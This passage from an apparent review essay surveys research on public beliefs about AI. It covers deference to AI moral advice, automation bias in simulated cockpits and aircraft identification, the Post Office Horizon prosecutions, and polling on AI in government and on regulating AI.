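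Myers and Everett's participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones even when both gave the same advice. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* adds that participants who agreed with an AI's decision still expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. People seem to treat a single good answer as weaker evidence of sound character when it comes from a machine.

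People take moral advice into account even when they know it comes from AI. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants read advice that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from ChatGPT and others thought it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional philosopher with a PhD. They then marked what the man should do on a 100-point scale.

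People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read the generous advice, with no significant difference between the two supposed authors. Participants still rated Shields as more reliable (58 against 51 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous. Because the study had so few participants, the true difference in persuasion could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 points in one direction to 13 in the other. This study alone therefore can't establish that the two advisors were equally persuasive.

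Larger studies give similar results. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones but still shifted their judgments towards AI advice. Everett and colleagues report that the shift was similar for human and AI advice. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference in how persuasive the two were. How helpful people found the advice did predict whether they changed their minds.

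Landes and colleagues then tested whether an AI's reputation matters. They told 490 people that they were trying out a new system called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible answers to their questions and the rest absurd, tangential ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible version's advice at 38 and the absurd version's at −33. All of them then received competent advice on a dilemma they had already answered. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the absurd version was about as persuasive as the sensible one.

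In the last experiment, giving good reasons for AdviceAI's recommendations made them no more persuasive than giving no reasons, although obviously bad reasons may have made them less persuasive. The researchers think people judge each reply separately, using a rule of thumb such as "this advice seems good enough". Part of the shift in people's answers may come from the procedure, because people who answer the same question before and after reading advice may feel they are supposed to reconsider. But the results make it risky to treat low trust ratings as protection against influence. Distrust may stop someone from asking a machine for moral advice but have little effect once they have read the answer.

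### Trusting the machine that agrees

People also judge a machine by whether they like its conclusion. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) worry that people will accept AI as independent when it supports their views and dismiss it as biased when it doesn't. Their three experiments, with 804 participants in total, measured trust, fairness and willingness to act, but not whether participants saw the AI as independent.

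Participants read about an AI system that had found a statistical anomaly in someone's decisions. In one story, it reported that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject same-sex couples, which would concern many liberals. In another, it reported that a judge ruled unusually often against corporations in pollution cases, which would concern many conservatives. Both stories presented the same type of evidence, and the anomaly did not prove prejudice in either.

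In the first experiment, people were more willing to have the loan manager or judge investigated when the finding suited their politics, but this had no clear effect on how trustworthy or fair they rated the AI. In the second, all three ratings rose with political agreement. The third measured participants' views on gay rights and the environment directly. Agreement again affected willingness to act and perceived fairness on both issues, but it affected trust only on gay rights. Liberals showed the stronger effect in the first two experiments, although Liu and Moore had expected conservatives to. However, about three-fifths of the participants leaned left and only a fifth leaned right.

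Judging a source partly by its conclusions can be rational. If a thermometer reads 40 degrees on a snowy day, it makes sense to doubt it, and someone with good grounds for thinking judges are fair to corporations can reasonably doubt an AI's finding to the contrary. The experiments also had no human investigator for comparison, so people may treat a human auditor's findings in the same way. Still, the experiments are evidence against the hope that opposing sides will accept a machine as a neutral referee because it has no politics of its own. In the third experiment, participants who thought well of AI in general trusted its verdict more and considered it fairer, but were not clearly more willing to see the judge or loan manager suspended.

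## Do these beliefs make people defer to machines that are wrong?

Liu and Moore's participants could not check whether the AI was right about the judge or the loan manager. To learn whether people follow a machine when it is wrong, researchers need a task whose right answer participants could find themselves. Psychologists studying automated cockpits used such tasks in the 1990s. They called it an error of commission when someone followed a machine's wrong instruction, and an error of omission when someone missed a problem that the machine did not flag.

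### Both errors in a simulated cockpit

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges were always right.

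According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

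Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the errors are. In a real cockpit, missing one engine fire would outweigh many prompt responses to routine events.

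### Three reasons to follow a wrong machine

The students may have been too busy with the joystick to look at the gauges. They may have noticed that the aid was usually right and stopped checking it. Or they may have assumed that a computer is accurate because it is a computer. Only the last explanation involves a belief about machines in general. Someone might defer to a human colleague in the same way because they were overworked or had found the colleague reliable.

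A good record does make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So improving a machine can make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes, even if they have no mistaken beliefs about machines in general.

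The students' estimates suggest that they relied on the aid without thinking it infallible. On average they believed it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. In a more realistic simulation that Aviation Today describes, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The researchers had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators were available.

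Skitka then tested whether people favour a computer when they can't overlook a source that contradicts it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story. The versions differed in how often the computer and the gauges were right and how far away the nearest airport was. With each choice scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. In a similar story about a car's warning system, the average was −0.01.

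Skitka concluded that people in the simulator obeyed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges, not because they looked and believed the computer over them. This is good evidence for inattention, but weaker evidence that belief in machines played no part. A gauge is a machine too, and people who have exact reliability figures have little need to rely on a general belief about machines. The belief could also have had an effect earlier, by making people think they didn't need to look.

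### Does a high opinion of AI predict the errors?

A more direct test is to ask people what they think of AI and then see who follows it when it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn came close to this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

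People least familiar with AI changed their answer after its advice an estimated 19 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 29 per cent for people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, people with moderate familiarity have heard enough about AI to be impressed but not enough to know its limits. However, the percentages include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't show which group relied on AI too much.

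The same experiment found a hint of the machine heuristic. When participants read that their adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. They switched most often for a human adviser described as extensively tested and trained. People may trust an untested machine more than an untested person, but this advantage disappears once the person has proved competent.

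Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and measured how often they followed wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The young civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures seem low partly because the AI was right in many of the trials. When it was wrong, the civilians followed it an estimated 18 per cent of the time and the cadets 8 per cent, after allowing for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

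Participants also rated their agreement with seven statements about AI, including that it is exciting, that it is sinister and that it is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Their ratings did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest link, and only one of the seven statements is about accuracy, so this is not a strong test of the machine heuristic. Another reason to doubt that beliefs about machines explain much here is that, across all advice, right and wrong, the young civilians changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI (11.1 and 12.1 per cent), and so did the cadets (6.1 and 6.5 per cent).

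As a group, the cadets were less impressed by AI's accuracy than the civilians were. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among the civilians agreement led by 27 percentage points. This doesn't show that scepticism protected the cadets, because they had also had military training, answered three years later, and were much better at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

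Jung and colleagues measured the machine heuristic itself in their experiment with tweets, some of which were inaccurate. The more strongly participants endorsed the heuristic, the more accurate they rated the claims and the more credible they rated the source. If this came from a belief about machines, it should have appeared mainly when the source was labeled as an AI news bot, but the human or AI label made no significant difference overall. Some people may give high ratings to everything, including statements about how good machines are. Participants also only rated the claims, and rating a false tweet as accurate has no consequences, unlike shutting down the wrong engine.

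People can also follow a machine they think badly of, as they did with the absurd version of AdviceAI. Its final advice was competent, though, so following it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

These studies offer little evidence that a general belief in machine accuracy is a major cause of automation bias. The best test would be to change the belief and then measure errors, which none of them did. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign people to read about either how consistent computers are or how often they fail, then give everyone the same aid with the same record and count how many of its mistakes each person follows.

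### When the machine's failure is obvious

The belief that machines are consistent can also turn people against them. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, had 541 Americans read either that a patient had died after brain surgery or that they themselves had lost a lawsuit. Either humans or an AI had performed the surgery or decided the case. On a five-point scale, participants rated the fairness of what happened at 2.72 for humans and 2.28 for AI, a difference of about d = 0.36.

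Jones-Jang and Park argue that people expect machines to perform perfectly and are therefore more disappointed when they fail. In their mediation analysis, participants rated the AI's performance as less consistent, which accounted for 0.10 of the 0.44-point gap. They also thought the AI had less control over the outcome, which made them more forgiving and narrowed the gap by 0.03. Most of the gap remains unexplained. Participants also judged consistency after reading about a single failure, so their answers don't show what they expected beforehand. The human surgeon was a veteran with a Harvard degree, while the robot surgeon had no stated qualifications, which could have made the robot's decision to operate seem more reckless.

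In a second experiment, 599 people imagined losing a lawsuit or being turned down for their dream job. Some read that experts had given them a 97 per cent chance of success, and others a 50 per cent chance. Those given a 50 per cent chance rated human and AI decisions about equally fair. Those given a 97 per cent chance judged the AI more harshly, but not the human. The researchers see this as further evidence that people punish machines for falling short of perfection. But the percentages described the person's chance of success, not the AI's reliability. A strong candidate rejected by a human can suppose that the interviewer disliked them or saw something that wasn't on paper. It is harder to imagine a machine doing either, so its decision may look like a mistake.

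This fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The same person could therefore trust a machine too much before its first obvious mistake and too little afterwards. This loss of confidence doesn't protect people from mistakes they don't see, and people who show automation bias usually haven't noticed that anything is wrong.

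### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

In 2022 two researchers in public administration reported experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more often than the expert, which suggests that people are not especially prone to defer to machines.

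A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it agrees with one's existing beliefs. It was about as strong for the human expert as for the algorithm, so it doesn't require any belief about machines.

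Selective adherence can still undo the benefit of an impartial machine. Suppose a program wrongly predicts poor performance for 20 good teachers from the majority and 20 from a minority. An official who checks the other evidence overrules 15 of the errors about majority teachers but only 5 of those about minority teachers. The remaining errors harm 5 majority teachers and 15 minority teachers, although the program made the same number of errors about each group. Anyone who trusts the outcome because "a computer did it" will overlook the official's part in it.

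In a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, the researchers again found no special deference to the algorithm, but they found no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after a national scandal in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence may return as the memory fades, but the experiment can't establish this.

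### The Post Office and the computer that was presumed correct

The British Post Office introduced accounting software called Horizon in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office could prosecute the subpostmaster who ran the branch. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from faulty software. A software error looked the same as a theft, so the subpostmasters had no obvious failure to point to.

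Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a computer's records in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to prove that the computer was operating properly. That rule ended in 2000. Since then, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

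Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes a low threshold for challenging the presumption, after which the prosecution must prove the computer's reliability to the criminal standard. But a defendant must first find some evidence of a fault, and the records that would reveal it may belong to the prosecutor. A shopkeeper who knows only that the total on the screen is wrong can't identify the faulty code.

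It isn't clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. It also reports the argument that the presumption effectively makes defendants prove that the computer was wrong. Mayer Brown notes that civil law had no equivalent presumption after 1995. Yet Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued in a civil court, also failed to show that Horizon was at fault. Judges and juries may have trusted the software without any rule requiring it.

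They also lacked information that could have made them doubt it. According to DIGIT, the government holds that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption can't protect against people who mislead a court. If a court never hears about a program's faults, the program will seem to have a good record, and even someone with no prior faith in computers might believe it.

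The case shows that believing a machine is correct can cause harm, but it is not evidence about whether people think machines are good. To convict a subpostmaster, people only had to believe that Horizon had added up the accounts correctly, not that it was fair, wise or well-meaning. The American adults in the 1970s who agreed that computers were mostly "error free" held a similar belief. Humans made the decisions that called for moral judgment, including whether to prosecute and what to disclose.

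The presumption was still in force when the House of Lords debated it on 10 March 2026. The government had asked for evidence about it in January 2025, but Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish complaining that the government had since put it in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system that made it. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that the minister would act through the rules of criminal procedure rather than a new statute. At the time, the first appeal over Capture, an older Post Office program, was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

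### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

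These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Teaching people about automation bias may help, but probably not enough. In another experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training. Those told only that they could check the aid's instructions obeyed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told that they must check obeyed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those taught about automation bias and how to avoid it obeyed 2.59, a clear improvement but still more than two in five. None of the training reduced errors of omission, and adding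 the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

Working in pairs didn't help either. This is a concern for a stricter rule in Article 14, under which two people must separately confirm a match from certain remote identification systems, such as those that recognize faces, before anyone acts on it. The student co-pilots, however, watched the same screen as the pilots while doing multiplication problems. Two officials who check a match independently may do better, provided that neither assumes the other has looked.

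## Do these beliefs affect which AI policies people support?

Governments both use AI and regulate it. A ministry can let a program decide who gets a visa, and a legislature can limit what AI companies may build. Someone who believes that machines are impartial might welcome the visa program without wanting fewer limits on the companies. Researchers can't measure attitudes toward government use and regulation separately if they ask only whether people are for or against AI.

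### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

*European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), a survey by Spain's IE University, asked people how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving the freed seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Fifty-one per cent of Europeans were in favour, though only 16 per cent were strongly in favour. News outlets reported in 2021 that half of Europeans wanted to replace their members of parliament with AI.

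That question combines several proposals. A person might say yes because they want a smaller parliament, regardless of who or what gets the empty seats. The question also states that the algorithm will work for the respondent personally, which no parliament could do for everyone because people's interests conflict. And it doesn't specify how many seats the algorithm would get, so a respondent could have pictured five or two hundred.

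The misquotation began at the university. The survey's own list of key findings includes the phrase "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", and the press release was titled *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. Five years later, *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* still cited the result as majority support for replacing national parliamentarians.

The survey also sampled few people per country. NBC Washington reports 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 in each if the university divided the sample evenly. A national figure from 250 people can easily be off by six points, so Germany's 46 per cent support doesn't show that most Germans were against the idea. The widest gaps are too big to be sampling error. Support was 66 per cent in Spain but 31 per cent in the United Kingdom, and 75 per cent in China but 40 per cent in the United States.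 Europeans aged 25 to 34 mostly liked the idea, while most of those over 55 did not.

Oscar Jonsson, the academic director of the centre that ran the survey, attributed the result to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy as a form of governance" (Sharecast News, *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI*, 2021). If he is right, the 51 per cent reflects people's views of politicians more than their views of machines.

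Answers to another question in the same survey support this reading. The question told people that AI's accuracy often surpasses that of humans, then asked whether they would rather have a human or AI decide various matters in their own lives. Even so, only 30 per cent of Europeans chose AI for their social welfare payments, 33 per cent for a work visa and 25 per cent for a mortgage. It would be odd to trust an algorithm with a nation's laws but not with one's own mortgage, which suggests that the first idea appeals to people because it means fewer politicians.

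The same university got a much lower figure in January 2019, when it polled 2,500 adults in western Europe. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of them would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. The 2019 question didn't propose cutting the number of politicians, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that support doubled in two years.

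### Less support for more authority

König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, avoided the problem by asking only about the machine's role. Members of a German online panel rated six possible uses of AI on a five-point scale. The uses ranged from routine administrative tasks, through helping ministries and parliamentarians prepare decisions, to making decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. Support fell as the machine's authority rose. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint, and only about 10 per cent of people rated the uses that would replace politicians at or above it.

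König also measured what kind of democracy people wanted. Technocratic views, which hold that experts should work out the best policies from knowledge, did not predict support for AI at any level. This may be surprising, because the popular picture of AI is a perfect expert with no feelings to distract it. People who valued pluralism and the chance to contest decisions were less favourable to replacing politicians with AI, and so were populists, who want politics to carry out a single will of the people. Those who would let politicians govern without holding them to any firm position were more favourable.

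AI optimism, a general attitude to AI outside politics, was the best predictor of support for AI in administration and AI that assists political decisions. Together with the other measures, it accounted for 41 and 35 per cent of the variation in support for these uses, but only 16 per cent for replacing politicians, where the coefficient for optimism was less than half as large. So people can think well of AI and still not want it to govern, perhaps because they see politics as a dispute over what the goals should be, which calculation alone can't settle.

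König's results also count against Jonsson's explanation, at least in Germany. Neither disaffection with politicians nor distrust of institutions clearly predicted support for AI. The only such link was that people who were less satisfied with how democracy works were somewhat more willing to let AI replace politicians. The two findings are compatible if unhappy voters like the idea of a smaller parliament and have little interest in the algorithm itself.

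### Does better knowledge make a machine acceptable?

Some researchers have studied people's faith in data rather than in machines. Lünich, in *Der Glaube an Big Data* ("The Belief in Big Data"), analyses the connected beliefs that large digital data sets yield knowledge and that this knowledge brings benefits. *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* applies a similar idea to government. It hypothesizes that people take an algorithm more seriously when its designers mention big data, such as the large number of features they used to train it, because this suggests complexity and therefore quality. Such a shortcut would resemble the machine heuristic, but the cue would be the size of the data set rather than the word "machine".

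Believing that AI has superior knowledge may make people more willing to accept automated decisions, but it doesn't seem to be enough. König cites a German study by Starke and Lünich on AI in European Union decision-making, which concluded that people may find AI unacceptable even if it delivers better results. Similarly, some Europeans wanted a human to decide on their visa even after reading that AI is often more accurate.

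A belief about machines in general also can't explain why people accept one use of AI and reject another, since a machine makes the decision in both. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, had 589 Americans rate the acceptability of AI uses drawn from a list of 100, which included letting AI determine criminal sentences. About 37 per cent of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses, so people agreed to a fair extent on which were less acceptable. Participants also ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted a use's average acceptability very accurately.

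That success is a little less impressive than it sounds, because calling something risky and dishonest is already close to calling it unacceptable. Still, accountability is a useful addition to the list of complaints about machines, because a person could believe a sentencing program is accurate, unbiased and even kind, but object that nobody would have to answer for its mistakes.

### What people expect from government AI

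The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports the widest recent evidence on AI in public services, from a 2025 survey across OECD member countries. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. The table counts ratings of 6 or more as confident.

| Outcome when government agencies use AI | Per cent confident |
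|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43 |
| Lower costs | 42 |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37 |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35 |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34 |
| Protection of personal information | 32 |

Thirty-five per cent of people expected none of the six, which was the most common answer. Twenty-two per cent expected five or all six.

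These answers fit poorly with both halves of the popular picture. If people saw government AI as an impartial calculator, fairness should rank near the top, and if they thought it would treat them as numbers, tailored services should rank near the bottom. The ranking is closer to the reverse. The OECD results also look less hopeful than the Ipsos survey, in which 55 per cent trusted AI not to discriminate. But Ipsos asked about AI itself, while the OECD asked what agencies would achieve with it, and someone may trust the program but doubt the agency. The surveys also covered different sets of countries, and the OECD's scale had a neutral midpoint. About a quarter of OECD respondents chose it or said they didn't know.

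Support for AI in government depends heavily on the question asked, as results from Estonia show. In 2021, 56 per cent of Estonians in the IE University sample liked the idea of algorithms in parliament. In the OECD survey, Estonia was among the countries where more than 40 per cent had little confidence in their government's use of AI. Opinion may have worsened in the four years between the surveys, but the IE University question also mentioned algorithms that would "maximise your interests", which is more appealing than a government agency using a new computer system.

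*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) found that only 8 per cent of residents of this Pennsylvania county had heard of a public algorithm that their local governments used. Yet 56 per cent said they were aware of public algorithms' impact on them, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Most were concerned about such algorithms, mainly about transparency (73 per cent), the lack of public involvement (65 per cent) and third-party access to the data (65 per cent). These concerns are about how officials run the system, so even a perfectly logical and well-meaning machine would not remove them.

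### Support for restricting AI

A large majority of Americans support restrictions on AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 per cent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Ninety-one per cent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

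Other polls that autumn had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, 64 per cent told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In a 2023 survey described in Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 30 per cent thought the pace was fine and 19 per cent were unsure. Worry has probably grown, but different organisations ran the two surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

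Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. This result would be expected if most people saw machines as neutral tools whose effects depend on who uses them. It also fits the finding by Eom and colleagues that many Americans think generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do.

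But people could have chosen human misuse for other reasons. They may think that autonomous agents are dangerous but years away, while scammers are already using AI. Or they may have a low opinion of people without finding machines reassuring. A forced choice also shows only which worry is greater. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and 73 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. To test the neutral-tool explanation, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether a machine can have aims of its own, and see whether those who say no are the ones who worry about misuse.

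Whether people worry more about autonomous agents or human misuse can't matter very much to their support for safety standards. Only 14 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents did not support the standards. Even if all of them were among the 33 per cent who worried more about autonomous agents, 58 per cent of that group must still have supported the standards. By the same reasoning, so did at least 73 per cent of those who worried more about human misuse.

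Distrust of the industry is another likely reason for the demand. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who thinks AI is harmless still has good reason to want inspections if they think the company that owns it is greedy.

### Which beliefs go with support for regulation?

Researchers have to measure beliefs and policy preferences in the same people to connect the two. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*. They asked whether AI would benefit the respondent and society, and whether AI should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They also measured four broader outlooks: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. In their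 structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once, these outlooks could affect support for policies both directly and through perceived benefit.

People who expected AI to be beneficial were much more likely to want it used, but this expectation was only weakly related to whether they wanted government to regulate it. The full model explained 20.1 per cent of the variation in support for regulation. Removing the paths from perceived benefit reduced this only to 19.0 per cent, while removing the paths from the four outlooks instead reduced it to 8.4 per cent. So people can want both AI and rules for it. City dwellers and people with higher incomes were more favourable than others to both, while older and more conservative people were less favourable to both.

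Egalitarians, who favour greater equality between groups, also tended to support AI, although they are often wary of other new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, a belief that machines are impartial would be influencing their political views, but the survey had no question about whether machines are fair. The suggestion is also less convincing because egalitarians were more supportive of AI weapons too, which a hope for fair treatment doesn't easily explain.

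The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey comes closer to testing this. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,099 American adults, collected between May and July 2023. One score averaged answers to three questions about slowing AI development. Another averaged answers to three questions about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. Trust in AI was the average of how far people trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. Perceived risk covered human extinction as well as harm to the respondent, other Americans and future generations.

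The table gives standardised coefficients from the full model. A coefficient of 0.49 means that if two people differ by one standard deviation on that measure but are alike on everything else in the model, the one with the higher score typically supports the policy by 0.49 standard deviations more. The model also controlled for age, gender, income, race and how often people encountered AI or news about it.

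| Measure | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| More conservative politics | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Education | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

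Perceived risk predicts support for restricting AI far more strongly than anything else. Part of this difference may come from the wording, because agreeing that AI will probably cause human extinction is close to agreeing that AI smarter than humans should be banned. Trust in AI is the next strongest predictor of views on slowing development. Its coefficients were about twice as large, at −0.37 and −0.39, before Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to the model. This drop could mean that people who trust AI see less danger in it and so want fewer restrictions. It could equally mean that people who see danger in AI stop trusting it, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

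### Party, institutions and knowledge

Political outlook mattered little in the AIMS data. Conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans (0.11) in a model with only demographic measures and exposure to AI, but this link was no longer significant in a model that also included trust and perceived risk. Conservatives in the 2021 survey were less keen on government regulation, perhaps because that question named the government. By July 2025, a survey described in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) found "overwhelming bipartisan support" for proposals to regulate AI.

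The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, although countries with more trust are not necessarily more optimistic. In the full AIMS model, trust in government was also associated with more support for restricting AI. Trust in government can therefore lead someone to support both government use of AI and government regulation of it.

The AIMS result depends on how trust was measured and which controls were used, though. Two of the three questions in the trust score asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and people who think regulation can't work have little reason to support it. With only the question about trust itself, the coefficients fell to 0.08 for both policies. Without any controls, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). They also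 tended to trust AI and the companies that make it. Trust in government went with support for restrictions only after controlling for trust in AI and those companies.

Knowledge of AI seems to affect attitudes to its use more than attitudes to its regulation. In the OECD survey, people who knew more were more optimistic about government AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared the public with 425 master's students who had just finished a course in AI. The students scored 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale of support for using AI, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation. Knowledge may also change what people fear. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment from Heinrich and Witko's *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, in which information about AI replacing jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew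 more about technology. Heinrich and Witko argue that people think both of their own jobs and of society, and neither motive requires a view on whether machines are good.

### Would belief in moral machines lower demand for regulation?

People who expect an intelligent machine to be moral will presumably see less danger in building one, and perceived danger is the strongest predictor of support for restrictions. If so, the participants who expected OmegaAI's morals to improve with its intelligence should be less supportive than others of slowing AI down.

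No published study appears to have tested this directly. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured perceived benefit, and Bullock and colleagues measured trust and risk, but neither team asked whether machines are fair, moral or cold. Trust is the closest substitute, but a weak one, because a person can trust a game-playing program to play well without having any opinion of its character. The negative coefficients for trust in AI are consistent with the prediction, but belief in the machines' competence could explain them equally well.

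Myers and Everett's results give a reason to doubt the first step of the argument. Their participants expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to be more moral, but did not reliably expect it to be less dangerous. If believing that a machine is good doesn't make people see it as less dangerous, it may not reduce their support for regulation much either.

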